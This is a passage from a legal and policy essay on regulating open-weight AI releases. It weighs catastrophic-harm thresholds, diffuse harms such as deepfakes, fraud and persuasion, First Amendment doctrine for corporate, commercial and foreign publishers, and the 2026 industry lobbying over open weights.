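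OpenAI's threshold of thousands of deaths was far higher than California's threshold of 50. The consequences help explain the difference, since crossing California's threshold means more paperwork, while crossing OpenAI's could mean that a model's weights are never released. SB 1047 did not follow this pattern, because it attached the strongest duty to the lowest damage figure.

In the framework by Tse and colleagues, Z.ai and Concordia AI sort models into three zones. Developers release green models in full, use staged or restricted access for yellow ones, and suspend the release of red ones. Z.ai took this middle approach with GLM-5.3. It had vetted security partners test the model in controlled settings, then widened access, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. The framework's red lines are unacceptable outcomes in particular fields, including cyberattacks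 and biological threats, but Tse and colleagues acknowledge that nobody had yet defined risk thresholds specific to open-weight models.

### Compute and capability as stand-ins for harm

Nobody can count deaths before a release, so lawmakers and companies use substitutes. Lawmakers mostly use computing power, which a developer can measure in advance. But computing power measures the effort put into training rather than the danger of the model. A developer that used 9 × 10²⁵ operations to train a model as dangerous as a covered one would have no duties under SB 53. The California legislature acknowledged this problem in the law's findings, which state that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and may need further legislation.

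Compute is a poor way to choose which weights stay private, and distillation makes it worse. A developer distils a model by training a smaller one on its outputs, which can preserve much of the larger model's ability at a fraction of the cost. New York's original RAISE Act covered distilled models that cost more than $5 million, but the amended definition has no such clause. Compute is a fair way to choose whose models need testing, which is roughly how the EU uses it.

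Capability is a better substitute, but it also leaves out much of what determines severity. A model that finds flaws in old medical devices is far more dangerous where hospitals cannot replace those devices. Tse and colleagues therefore judge a model's risk by its capability, the setting in which people use it, the people who might misuse it, and society's ability to withstand the damage. By this standard, the same model can be above the threshold in one society and below it in another. This account of harm is persuasive, but it is awkward to apply to open weights because a release reaches every country at once. A developer following it would have to set its threshold for the least prepared country, and no large developer appears to do so.

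### The case for a high, listed set of harms

These defects are a reason to use compute and capability as signs that a regulator should look closer, and to base the release decision on a short list of grave harms. A list tells developers what to test for and prevents officials from adding whatever the public fears that year. The phrase "the society as a whole" in the European definition could cover a model that writes persuasive political messages, as could many looser standards if alarmed officials read them broadly. Withholding weights also burdens everyone who would have used them well, which is easier to justify to prevent an epidemic than to prevent a wave of petty fraud that existing criminal law already covers.

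The threshold for banning the release of a model's weights should probably be higher than 50 deaths. In July 2016 a man drove a hired lorry into a crowd in Nice and killed 86 people. Nobody banned lorries in response, because they are useful and attackers have other ways to kill as many people. A ban on publishing weights makes more sense for harms that ordinary tools seldom cause, such as epidemics and long failures of power or water supplies, which could kill thousands. Attacks that people direct should count as well as those that a model carries out alone. A threshold of 50 deaths is reasonable for a duty to test and report, which costs a large company little.

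A high threshold excludes a model that would help somebody kill 40 people, and requiring a single incident excludes damage that builds up in small amounts. The list of harms may also go out of date. SB 1047 would have covered other harms of comparable severity, giving officials back some of the discretion that the list removed. Under SB 53, a state department must review every year from 2027 whether the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer need updating. The review does not cover the definition of catastrophic risk, so adding a harm would take a new vote of the legislature. That is slow, but the delay seems worth accepting for a power to stop publication.

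## Harms spread over many victims

So far, people who misuse open-weight models have mostly harmed one victim at a time, for example by emptying someone's bank account or making a fake nude picture of a classmate. A rule that covers only single disasters, as California's does, excludes these harms no matter how many there are.

Harm of this kind is diffuse, which means that it has four features.

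- It falls on many victims, who usually do not know one another.
- The injuries are small or scattered. A fake sexual picture can devastate the person it shows, so "small" describes the effect of one injury on society rather than on the victim.
- Many hands cause it. Thousands of users act separately, with different models and tools.
- It comes with delay. The injuries build up over months or years after a release, and some victims find out late or never.

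An epidemic also has many victims, but stopping the one outbreak would have saved them all, whereas no single arrest would stop fraud. Diffuse harm differs too from harm that may never happen. Somebody will certainly lose money to a scam today, but it is uncertain how many of today's scams would have failed without a particular model.

Four kinds of diffuse harm come up most often in arguments about open weights: sexual deepfakes (realistic fake images of identifiable people) and child abuse imagery, fraud, small-scale computer crime, and mass-produced persuasive or false content.

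### Two hundred thousand thefts

Suppose criminals run an open-weight model on their own machines to write messages that seem to come from a victim's relatives. Over three years they steal $6,000 from each of 200,000 people. (These figures are invented.) The total loss is

200,000 × $6,000 = $1.2 billion.

American agencies value preventing one death at $13 million, so the $1.2 billion lost to the thefts is as bad as about 92 deaths. The thefts do not count as a catastrophe under the standards of California, New York or Illinois, because the largest single incident cost $6,000. The same amount of damage would have counted in all three states if a model had done it to a power grid in one night with nobody directing it.

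The speech tests do not cover the thefts either. The criminals commit about 183 a day, so some theft is always imminent, but there is never a moment when a loss of $1.2 billion is imminent. The last-chance condition, under which a government may act early if nothing after the release would prevent the harm, also fails, at least on paper, because banks can still block each payment. (In the example, they failed to do so 200,000 times.)

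Causation is just as difficult. In the *Hit Man* case, the judges could compare one book with one murderer's actions, point by point. A court looking at the thefts would face 200,000 separate chains of events, and in each the thief might have used another model or written the message himself. The developer knows only that some of its users are criminals, and that kind of knowledge did not make Twitter liable in *Taamneh*.

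Most lists of grave harms also omit the thefts. Meta's framework and the European definition of systemic risk might cover them, but neither makes clear whether 200,000 thefts would be enough.

### Sexual deepfakes and images of child abuse

The evidence linking a diffuse harm to open weights is strongest for sexual images. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025), a study from the Oxford Internet Institute, counted image models that people had trained further to depict a particular person. It found 34,439 of these variants tagged "Celebrity" on Civitai, a site for sharing image models. Users had downloaded them about 14.9 million times since November 2022. Some of the people depicted were hardly famous, and one had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. The study also examined about 2,000 deepfake variants of two open model families, Stable Diffusion and Flux, and found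 that 96% depicted women.

These figures are for models and downloads, and nobody knows how many pictures people made. Not every picture was sexual. Only 14.5% of the celebrity variants had the tag "sexy", although Civitai's rules against sexual depictions of real people gave uploaders a reason to hide that purpose.

This practice depends on open weights. Someone who has the base model can make a variant from as few as 20 photographs, in about 15 minutes on a powerful home computer, and can then run it without any filter. Hawkins and colleagues also found that uploads of celebrity variants jumped in August 2024, when Black Forest Labs released Flux. By December, 44% of the new Flux variants on Civitai depicted real people. Uploads were already rising before August, so Flux does not explain all of the growth, but the jump suggests that a better open model can add to a harm even when older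 models are already public.

Child abuse images are a much graver harm. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British organisation that finds such material online and works to remove it, reports in *Harm without limits* (2026) that its analysts assessed 8,029 realistic AI-generated images and videos in 2025. The number of videos rose from 13 in 2024 to 3,443 in 2025. The Free Press Journal's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (2026) reports that analysts assessed 6,310 still images in the first half of 2026, up from just over 4,500 in all of 2025.

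AI-generated material still makes up a small share of confirmed reports of child abuse imagery. The Star's *AI used to generate thousands more child abuse videos in 2025* (2026) gives a total of 312,030 confirmed reports that year. Only 491 reports, or roughly one in 600, contained realistic AI-generated material, according to The Independent's *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026). But analysts see only part of the problem, because offenders also share files through encrypted networks and keep them on their own computers.

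How offenders behave matters more for a decision about open weights than the totals do. The Internet Watch Foundation reports that open models remain offenders' "tool of choice" because they run offline and without moderation. Members of some dark-web forums warn one another against hosted services such as xAI's Grok Imagine because they fear the company could identify them. A hosted model is therefore no substitute for an open one for these offenders, so the usual argument that they could get the same thing elsewhere is weak. That argument is stronger when an equally good open model is already public.

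Some variants continue the abuse of known victims. In December 2025 one forum offered 202 variants, including some that offenders had trained to produce likenesses of such victims. The foundation describes a woman it calls Olivia, whose abuser filmed her between the ages of three and eight. She is now in her twenties, and offenders can download free models trained on those pictures.

In the first half of 2026, British children also made 420 reports of fake images of themselves to a service that helps them get sexual images removed, more than in all of 2025. CADE's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* (2026) cautions that some of these images may come from ordinary editing software, so the figure cannot be read as a count of AI misuse, or of open-weight misuse in particular.

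### Fraud and small break-ins

The link to open weights is weaker for fraud. Fraudsters need fluent, plausible text, which hosted models and older open-weight models can already write. A new release therefore probably adds little for most of them, though running a model themselves means they can't lose access through an account ban. The FBI received about 860,000 complaints of internet crime in 2024, with reported losses of more than $16 billion, but these totals do not show how many criminals used a language model, or which one.

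Small break-ins are a greater concern because successive open-weight models are still getting better at hacking, as the tests of Kimi K3 showed. If a thousand small firms each lost a week's work to such attacks, the losses would not count under any American statute on catastrophic risk. Nobody has measured how often such attacks happen.

### Persuasion and false content

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on persuasion with 6,923 people. Participants in the main experiments rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100. They then exchanged text messages, typically for about 14 minutes, with a model or a person who tried to persuade them, and rated the proposal again. A control group chatted about a neutral topic.

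The models moved people 4.6 points further than elite debaters did, although the debaters had helped to choose the topics and had about eight hours of paid preparation. The models also beat professional canvassers by 5.9 points. In the last experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, people who had talked to a model gave about 21 pence more, and people who had talked to a canvasser gave about 7 pence more.

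The models' effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 when the researchers contacted participants again, typically ten months later. The effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable. The donation experiment had no detectable effect on a new decision to give about four and a half months later.

These experiments tested only hosted models, from Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google, so they did not measure how persuasive any open-weight model is. The models wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers made a model write as briefly and slowly as a debater, its advantage over coached debaters disappeared. Open-weight models can also write quickly and at length, which is a reason to expect them to be similarly persuasive. But a campaign could get the same help from a hosted model, so releasing weights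 mainly adds the ability to run a covert campaign that no company can see or stop.

Restricting a model for being too persuasive raises a serious free-expression objection. Freedom of speech protects the right to change people's minds by argument. The government would have to treat a changed opinion as an injury, and officials would be tempted to count only the changes they disliked. A person who changes his mind has usually lost nothing that a court could restore. Even falsehoods have some protection, since in *United States v. Alvarez* (2012) the Supreme Court struck down a law against lying about military medals.

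Supporters of a restriction could reply that Brandeis's remedy of more speech depends on an audience that can recognise a bad argument. Hackenburg and colleagues found that persuasion rose with the number of factual claims in a conversation, whether or not the claims were accurate, and that participants hardly noticed which persuaders were misleading them. This is a real problem, but it also applies to human persuaders, and nobody proposes to license them. Long conversations are also difficult to arrange outside a paid study, so a persuasive model may not reach many voters.

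Restricting weights could also increase a danger that Hackenburg and colleagues describe. If every side relies on the best models, power may pass to the companies that decide which positions their models will argue for. A small party with its own copy of a good open-weight model would depend less on those companies. The better target is deception about who is speaking, such as the use of fake voters, because a law can forbid it regardless of which model wrote the messages.

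### How courts have treated cumulative harm

American courts have usually required more than a claim of aggregate harm to justify restricting speech. The main exception is *New York v. Ferber* (1982), in which the Supreme Court upheld a New York law that banned selling films of children in sexual acts even when the films were not legally obscene.

The justices considered the whole trade in these films. A film permanently records a child's abuse, and its circulation adds to the injury. Sales also give producers a reason to abuse more children, so the state may try to eliminate the market. New York did not have to prove that Ferber's two sales had led to any particular act of abuse. The Court was reasoning about aggregate harm, although every film of this kind had an identifiable victim from the start.

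In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), the Supreme Court refused to extend *Ferber* to images that only appear to show children, including computer-generated ones. The government argued that such images whet abusers' appetites and help them seduce children. Justice Anthony Kennedy answered that the link to actual abuse was "contingent and indirect". The challengers had not contested a separate ban on altered pictures of real children, and Kennedy remarked that such pictures were closer to *Ferber*.

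A model trained on pictures of a real victim therefore falls under *Ferber*. A general image model that could produce a wholly invented child is harder to restrict on this reasoning, although prosecutors can still charge people who make obscene images with it. Part of *Ashcroft* may not last. Justice Clarence Thomas, who agreed with the result, wrote that the government might have a stronger case if defendants could escape conviction by claiming that real images were computer-generated. The Internet Watch Foundation now reports that its analysts can often recognise an AI image only because they know the victim.

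*Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011) is the hardest of these cases for arguments that rely on small effects. California had banned the sale of violent video games to children, citing studies that linked the games to aggression. The Supreme Court struck down the law 7–2. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote for the majority that the studies showed correlation at best, and that the effects they found were small and no different from those of cartoons. California had to show a direct causal link, and "ambiguous proof" was not enough. Justice Stephen Breyer, dissenting, would have deferred to the legislature's reading of the studies.

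Part of Scalia's criticism would not apply to Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, because they assigned participants at random and so could show what caused the change of opinion. The experiments would still not show an injury. For sexual images the injury is plain, but the evidence does not establish which model people used or whether they would otherwise have used another.

### Laws against particular uses and tools

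Legislators have mostly targeted what people do with a model, or models that serve one harmful purpose, which has let them avoid adding up harm across many victims.

The Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025, makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish an intimate image of an identifiable person without consent, including a realistic computer-made one. Since May 2026, sites that host users' posts have also had to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request. Critics fear that sites will remove lawful images rather than check each request in time. The Act does not punish someone who makes such an image without publishing it, and it does not restrict the model used to make it.

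The Free Press Journal reports that Britain has made it illegal to adapt an AI model to create child abuse images or to distribute such a model, with a sentence of up to five years. The Internet Watch Foundation noted in March 2026 that no American federal law explicitly criminalises these image generators.

The European Union's ban is the widest. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) adds two prohibited practices to the AI Act, covering child abuse material and realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The prohibitions apply from 2 December 2026, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *The 2026 revision of the AI Act* (2026). The Next Web's *Brussels strikes deal to thin out AI Act and outlaw nudification apps* (2026) traces the ban to a scandal in late 2025 over Grok, a chatbot whose users had undressed people in photographs. Grok is a hosted service,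 so closed models cause this kind of harm too.

Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) explains that a user breaks the rule only by using a system for the forbidden purpose. A provider breaks it if it intends the system to make such images, or if it offers, without reasonable and adequate safeguards, a system whose design makes them a foreseeable and reproducible result.

The rule about safeguards could affect general-purpose image models, and its effect on open weights is unclear. The ban concerns AI systems, and a weights file alone is strictly a model, which needs other software to become a system. But the official reasoning, reproduced in *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, mentions open-source releases in discussing what corrections to expect from a provider, so legislators evidently had them in mind. Under the recitals, safeguards should also withstand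 foreseeable attempts to get around them "without significant technical modification". The developer of an open model is fairly safe if 15 minutes of further training counts as a significant modification, but otherwise hardly any open image model could comply.

| Rule | What it forbids | Could it stop the release of a general model? |
|---|---|---|
| Take It Down Act | Publishing an intimate image without consent | No |
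| British offence | Adapting a model to make child abuse images, or distributing such a model | No |
| EU ban, intended purpose | Offering a system meant to make the forbidden images | No |
| EU ban, missing safeguards | Offering a system that foreseeably makes them and lacks adequate safeguards | Possibly, for image and video models |

According to the recitals, the ban is a justified limit on free expression. For intimate images, it covers only realistic depictions of identifiable people and allows those made with consent. The part on child abuse material has neither limit and extends to wholly synthetic images. Both parts require only reasonable measures from providers of general systems, and the part on child abuse material exempts testers who check whether a system complies. Without this exemption, a developer could commit a crime by testing whether its own model can be made to produce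 abuse images.

### Punishing users or counting the total

One answer to harms spread over many victims is to punish the people who commit the crimes, restrict models built for those crimes, and leave general-purpose weights unrestricted. Fraud and the distribution of child abuse images are crimes regardless of the software used. Under this approach, honest users keep access to general-purpose models, and developers do not have to predict how strangers will use them.

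Purpose-built models are also fairly easy to find, since their makers usually name them after the person they depict. Hawkins and colleagues traced 975 celebrity variants on Civitai to a single account. A hosting site's rules may also affect how many of these models it holds. Hugging Face, which forbade content depicting people without their consent, held 197 of the deepfake variants the researchers labelled, while Civitai, which had no such general rule, held 1,884, though the two sites also attract different users.

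This answer is hard to enforce. Police will not investigate 200,000 thefts, many of them committed from abroad. By the time a site removes a picture after 48 hours, the victim's whole school may have seen it. Files that turn a general model into a harmful one are small and work offline, so people can share them privately after a site deletes them. The distinction between general and purpose-built models also matters less when anybody can convert the first into the second in 15 minutes.

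The alternative is an aggregate-harm test, under which a regulator adds up the small injuries and may restrict a release if the total is as bad as a disaster. Pollution law already works roughly this way, since officials limit a factory's emissions without identifying anyone its smoke made ill. Courts have also found ways to divide responsibility. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), women who had developed cancer or other growths because their mothers took the drug DES could not tell which company had made the pills. The California Supreme Court let them claim from manufacturers in proportion to each firm's market share.

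Attribution is harder for models because the number of downloads is a poor guide to how many crimes people commit with a model. In *Sindell* the women claimed that the drug itself had injured them, and each firm's share of the harm could be fairly estimated from its sales. Estimates of the total harm from a model also depend heavily on how many crimes would have happened without it. Suppose that 150,000 of the 200,000 thefts would have happened anyway. The release then added 50,000 thefts, or $300 million in losses. If the figure of 150,000 is off by up to a quarter in either direction, the added loss could be anywhere from $75 million to $525 million.

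A test that looked only at the total would also condemn the telephone and email, which criminals have used for far more than 200,000 thefts. Any popular tool accumulates victims. An aggregate test is therefore acceptable only with stronger proof than a rule about disasters needs, and with conditions such as these:

- The injuries are crimes or civil wrongs against identifiable people, which excludes changed opinions and offensive content.
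- The government counts only what the release adds to the models already public, over a fixed period, and compares it with what lawful users would lose.
- The estimate rests on a sample of real cases in which investigators established which tools the offenders used. A capability score is not enough.
- Punishing users, removing purpose-built models and requiring safeguards have failed, or the government can show why they would.
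- The proof is clear and convincing, a standard that American courts place above the ordinary "more likely than not".

A test this strict would seldom stop the release of a language model. No such sample exists for fraud, and the test would not cover persuasion. Image and video models are more likely to meet it, because offenders prefer open ones, the victims are identifiable, and the release of Flux suggests that one model can make a difference. Even for these models, the first step should be a condition on release. Developers can remove sexual images and pictures of children from the training data. This is harder to undo than training a model to refuse, although a determined user can still train the model on such images.

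The aggregate test requires a sample of real cases, which exists only after people have had the model for some time. By then, a restriction can no longer reach their copies, whatever the standard of proof. The test is therefore useful mainly for regulating successor models. A regulator that had shown what people did with one image model could set conditions for the next version before its weights were released.

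## Companies as the publishers of weights

Any conditions a regulator attached to the next version of a model would fall mostly on companies, because few other publishers can afford to train a capable one. If weights are speech, a company could challenge the conditions under the First Amendment. American courts have mostly rejected the argument that a business deserves less protection than a person, although they treat some of what businesses publish differently.

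### Corporate speakers

Massachusetts once made it a crime for banks and other businesses to spend money on a referendum campaign unless the question materially affected their business. Two banks and three companies that wanted to oppose a proposed income tax challenged the law, and the Supreme Court struck it down by five votes to four in *First National Bank of Boston v. Bellotti* (1978). Justice Lewis Powell asked whether the law restricted speech that the First Amendment exists to protect, not whether corporations have the same rights as people. He reasoned that an argument about a tax informs voters equally well if a bank pays for it.

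*Citizens United v. FEC* (2010) added a second rationale. A non-profit corporation wanted to offer a film hostile to Hillary Clinton on television before the 2008 primaries, but federal law barred corporations from paying for such broadcasts close to an election. Justice Anthony Kennedy, writing for another five-justice majority, treated a corporation as an association of citizens, who do not lose their right to speak by organising.

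The association rationale fits a campaigning group better than an AI company, whose shareholders mostly want a return and may have no opinion about open weights. The rationale based on listeners' rights applies to both, but under it a company's right to release a model is only as strong as people's right to receive it.

The dissenters in both cases thought corporate form should matter. Justice Byron White wrote in *Bellotti* that states grant corporations special advantages, such as limited liability, to help the economy grow, and need not let them use the resulting wealth to dominate politics. In *Citizens United*, Justice John Paul Stevens stressed that corporations have no consciences or beliefs of their own, and that foreigners may control them. Both justices were worried about elections, so their opinions offer little direct support for restricting a model that can attack computer networks.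 White's point about limited liability is still useful, because if a release causes more damage than the company is worth, shareholders lose only their investment and the victims bear the rest. That is an argument for compulsory insurance, which a legislature can require without limiting what anybody says.

### Free downloads and commercial speech

Speech does not lose First Amendment protection because the speaker wants to profit from it, since newspapers and novels are also sold for profit. But courts give less protection to commercial speech, which at its core is speech that proposes a commercial transaction. In *Central Hudson Gas & Electric v. Public Service Commission* (1980), the Supreme Court struck down New York's ban on utility advertisements that encouraged people to use electricity. The Court's test allows a state to ban commercial speech that is misleading or promotes something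 illegal. For other commercial speech, according to LawAI, a court asks whether the government's interest is substantial, whether the rule directly advances it, and whether the rule is more extensive than necessary.

Open weights are free to download, but their publishers usually expect to earn money from them. Laboratories sell hosted access to the same models, cloud companies rent out the computers that run them, and hosting sites sell services to their visitors. Shepard (2026) notes in Fortune that open-weight models could increase chip sales for companies like Nvidia, which publishes its own models.

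*Bolger v. Youngs Drug Products* (1983) shows what else a court would look for. A condom manufacturer mailed pamphlets to the public, some of which discussed sexually transmitted disease in general terms. The Supreme Court classed them as commercial speech because they were advertisements, referred to a particular product, and had an economic motive. It said that none of these facts alone would necessarily have been enough.

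Economic motive is the only feature of commercial speech present in the release of a weights file. The file does not advertise chips or describe a cloud service, and most of its users never see the company's sales material. Similarly, a console maker may give away a video game to sell consoles, but the game is still not an advertisement. So weights, if they are speech at all, are probably not commercial speech, even when the publisher profits from related products.

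The announcement that accompanies a release is commercial speech under *Bolger* because it names the product, compares its scores with those of rivals and gives directions for renting access. If a company announced that its model could not help anyone make a weapon, knowing that its own tests had shown it could, the government could punish the false claim without deciding whether the weights are speech.

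Classifying the weights themselves as commercial speech would probably also do little to help a regulator, because the *Central Hudson* test is a form of intermediate scrutiny, which courts would likely apply to a release restriction anyway.

*Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011) limits a legislature's power to single out businesses. Pharmacies sold data companies records of what each doctor prescribed. The data companies leased the records to drug manufacturers, whose salespeople used them to tailor their pitches. Vermont barred the sale and use of these records for marketing without the doctor's consent, but allowed researchers and others to obtain them. The Supreme Court struck down the law 6–3 because it targeted particular speakers and a particular message, and held that it would fail even under the more lenient test for commercial speech. Justice Stephen Breyer, dissenting, considered the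 law an ordinary regulation of commerce.

A law that barred companies from publishing weights but let a university post the same file would invite the same challenge. It would also be bad policy, since the file is equally dangerous from either source. But *Sorrell* does not imply that courts must strike down every rule about commercial releases. Vermont had admitted that it wanted to make salespeople less persuasive, whereas a government trying to prevent an epidemic has a purpose unrelated to persuasion.

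### Compelled disclosure

American states have mostly regulated AI companies by requiring them to publish information, and the legal limits on such requirements depend a good deal on whether the speech is commercial. The rule most lenient to states comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). An Ohio lawyer had advertised that clients would owe no legal fees if they lost, without mentioning that they might owe court costs. The Supreme Court held that Ohio could require him to disclose this. A state may require a business to include "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about what it offers if the requirement is reasonably related to preventing deception and is not unduly burdensome.

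In 2026 a federal court applied this body of law to AI developers. California's Assembly Bill 2013 requires anyone who makes a generative AI system available to Californians, even for free, to publish a summary of its training data covering twelve topics, such as who owns the data and whether it includes personal information. Elon Musk's company xAI sued, and on 4 March Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continued. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reproduces much of his ruling.

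Bernal treated the summaries as commercial speech because they help people choose between models. A buyer might want to know, for example, whether a developer trained a model on medical data. He found the *Zauderer* standard tempting but applied *Central Hudson*, since the Supreme Court has rarely used *Zauderer* outside cases about misleading advertisements. He also wrote that xAI had shown a "distinct possibility" of winning later, so the ruling is a modest victory for California. xAI appealed, and *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law* (Atkins, 2026) reports that the appeals judges appeared sceptical of its case at a hearing on 18 November.

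Those judges cited an earlier Ninth Circuit ruling on climate reports that may matter more for AI safety laws than xAI's case does. In *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez*, decided on 9 November 2026, a divided panel considered two California laws that require such reports. WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026) explains how the majority distinguished among the required reports.

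- A company's own emissions are facts about its own operations, and investors use them. Requiring a report of them regulates commercial speech and probably survives intermediate scrutiny.
- Emissions by suppliers, customers and other outsiders are too remote from the company's operations to count as commercial speech. The duty to report them probably fails strict scrutiny.
- Reports on climate-related financial risk call for speculative and contested judgements, so that law also probably fails.

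The ruling is preliminary, and further review is likely. National Law Review's *Ninth Circuit Limits California Climate Disclosure Laws* (2026) reports that the dissenting judge would have blocked the whole emissions law, reasoning that information does not become commercial speech just because investors might find it useful.

Applied to AI, this reasoning favours requiring a company to report how its model scored on a hacking test, which describes its own product, over requiring it to predict how strangers will misuse downloaded weights. Such predictions describe what outsiders might do, as did the reports that the majority rejected. California's SB 53 requires both kinds of information from large developers, since their reports on new models must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk. A state could argue that a developer is more closely connected to a weapon made with its model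 than a car company is to its customers' exhaust fumes. That may be right, but a legislature drafting a new law would be safer requiring test results, test methods and incident reports than forecasts.

Özden assumes that SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act would have to pass only rational-basis review because they do not regulate a model's values. After *Sanchez*, that looks too optimistic, at least for the parts that make a company publish its opinions. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the same appeals court had ruled against a law requiring social media companies to report how they defined categories such as hate speech. According to extracts on The Volokh Conspiracy, the judges reasoned that the reports were not advertisements, that the companies had no economic motive for the reports' content, and that the reports conveyed a view about which categories to prohibit.

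A volunteer who publishes a model and sells nothing has no customers to inform. A court might therefore find that the same disclosure rule regulates commercial speech when it applies to Meta but fully protected speech when it applies to the volunteer.

### Foreign publishers

Many of the strongest open-weight models come from Chinese companies, which have a much weaker First Amendment claim than American ones. Congress required groups that received American money to fight HIV abroad to declare their opposition to prostitution, and the Supreme Court struck down that condition for American groups. In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society* (2020), the Court held, by five votes to three, that their separately incorporated foreign affiliates could not object to the condition, because foreign organisations operating abroad have no First Amendment rights.

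When a company has offices in the United States and another country, it is hard to say whose speech is at stake. Justice Amy Coney Barrett raised this problem in her concurrence in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a case about how social media companies moderate posts. She asked whether the First Amendment would protect a platform's choices if executives abroad made them and Americans carried them out. She did not answer the question, and no other justice joined her opinion.

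The Court again avoided the question in *TikTok v. Garland* (2025). Congress had barred American app stores and hosting companies from distributing TikTok unless its Chinese parent, ByteDance, sold it. The justices assumed without deciding that the law burdened protected speech. They unanimously upheld it under intermediate scrutiny because the Chinese government might obtain the data TikTok collected about 170 million American users. They stressed that the ruling was narrow.

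These cases matter because the Trump administration was weighing sanctions against Chinese laboratories in July 2026 over the alleged theft of American technology, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia, Microsoft and other tech giants back open-source AI models* (2026). A laboratory in Beijing might publish weights that an American site hosts and an American downloads.

The laboratory has no First Amendment claim of its own for what it does in China. An American subsidiary that trained or published the model would have a better argument, but the government would raise Barrett's question about who made the decisions.

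An American site that hosts Chinese weights can sue in its own name to challenge a ban. *TikTok* shows that Congress may order American intermediaries to drop a foreign product. But the justification in that case, preventing China from collecting Americans' data, does not easily extend to weights, which send no data to China when run on a private machine. If the government justified the ban by the risk of misuse, it would have to explain why it left equally capable American models online. A ban on models made with stolen technology would be easier to defend if the government could prove the theft.

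Sanctions also raise a statutory problem. The Berman Amendment, a 1988 statute that Congress widened in 1994, stops the president from using emergency economic powers to block trade in "information or informational materials" in any format. In 2020 federal trial judges relied on it when they blocked President Trump's first attempt to ban TikTok. Whether weights are informational materials is as unsettled as whether they are speech. Congress could avoid the problem by passing a new law, as it later did for TikTok.

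An American who downloads the files can rely on the right to receive foreign publications, which the Supreme Court recognised in *Lamont*. That claim is strong if officials object to a model because it repeats the Chinese government's opinions, but much weaker if they can show that the model helps people make pathogens, since few people need that capability to read or study anything. An American who trains the model further and publishes the result also has whatever rights other domestic publishers have.

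### The July 2026 letter and Anthropic's answer

Moonshot's release of Kimi K3 set off a campaign in Washington, and both sides had commercial interests. Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and 22 others published an open letter defending open weights on 24 July 2026. Microsoft shepherded the letter, according to *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026). In *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*, Constantin (2026) noted that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had not signed on the first day and suggested that they had the most to gain from a crackdown.

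That suggestion now looks wrong for two of the three companies, Google and OpenAI. Both are among the roughly 270 organisations listed in the August version of the letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Anthropic is not on the list. The other signatories include Amazon, Hugging Face and Black Forest Labs, which makes the image model Flux. A few are non-profits, including Mozilla, the Linux Foundation and the research group EleutherAI, but none are universities.

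The signatories argue that open weights let businesses avoid dependence on a single provider and match a cheaper model to each task, and that closed models create a few points whose failure would affect everybody. They ask the government to pay for shared datasets and evaluation tools, and to widen access to computing power for start-ups and researchers. Many signatories would benefit, because companies that rent out computers or sell software built on models do better if the models are cheap. AsiaOne notes that the chiefs of Microsoft and Palantir had publicly promoted open models as a way for customers to control costs.

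Some officials were reportedly considering a ban on American businesses using Chinese open-weight models. Dario Amodei opposed the ban in a statement on the website of Anthropic, which sells access to closed models. He argued that attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses, and conceded that a ban would protect American AI companies from competition. A court applying intermediate scrutiny would probably also raise his point about attackers, since a rule that misses them does little to advance its purpose.

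He asked for three other measures:

- no sales of powerful chips or chipmaking equipment to China;
- action against industrial-scale distillation of other companies' models;
- mandatory safety testing of every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, before release.

These measures would also help Anthropic, because limits on chips and distillation would slow the laboratories that undercut its prices, and a testing rule costs less for a company that already runs such tests. But the testing rule would apply to Anthropic's own models too, which makes it hard to dismiss as a way to hold back rivals. Amodei also wants to exempt less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities.

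Amodei and the signatories disagree mainly about facts. The signatories think that wide access lets defenders find and repair weaknesses. He thinks the opposite is at least as likely, especially in biology, where an attacker might make a virus quickly while a defence takes years. He would settle the question by testing models before release. That would settle only part of it, because tests can show what a model does but not how quickly hospitals will respond.

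A commercial interest does not make either argument wrong, and the law does little to discourage self-interested lobbying. In *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961), the Supreme Court held that antitrust law did not stop railroads from campaigning for laws that would hurt truckers. Legislators therefore have to discount self-interested claims themselves, and should give the most weight to independently checked claims.

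### Duties by size and by capability

The best reason to ask more of companies is that they are better able to employ biologists to test a model, hire outside evaluators, buy insurance and pay damages. The speaker's standing, one of the Rabat Plan's factors, matters little for weights, but the publisher's resources matter because they affect how well it can find and prevent harm.

| Publisher | Ability to test | Ability to pay for harm | Reasonable duty |
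|---|---|---|---|
| Large company | High | High, unless it releases through a thinly funded subsidiary | Full testing, outside review, insurance |
| University | Expert staff but small budgets | Moderate | The same tests for a model with a grave capability, with public help to run them |
| Volunteer group | Low | Almost none | The same, with the supplier of computing power as a second check |
| Individual who re-uploads | Almost none | Almost none | Not to publish leaked weights, and to stop sharing a file after notice of a valid order |

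Universities have the strongest speech claims of these publishers, because courts have long protected academic research. Mark and Scher think commercial research is probably protected too, though perhaps less. This difference matters more for papers than for weights, since a professor who can publish everything about a model except its weights can still take part in the scientific debate.

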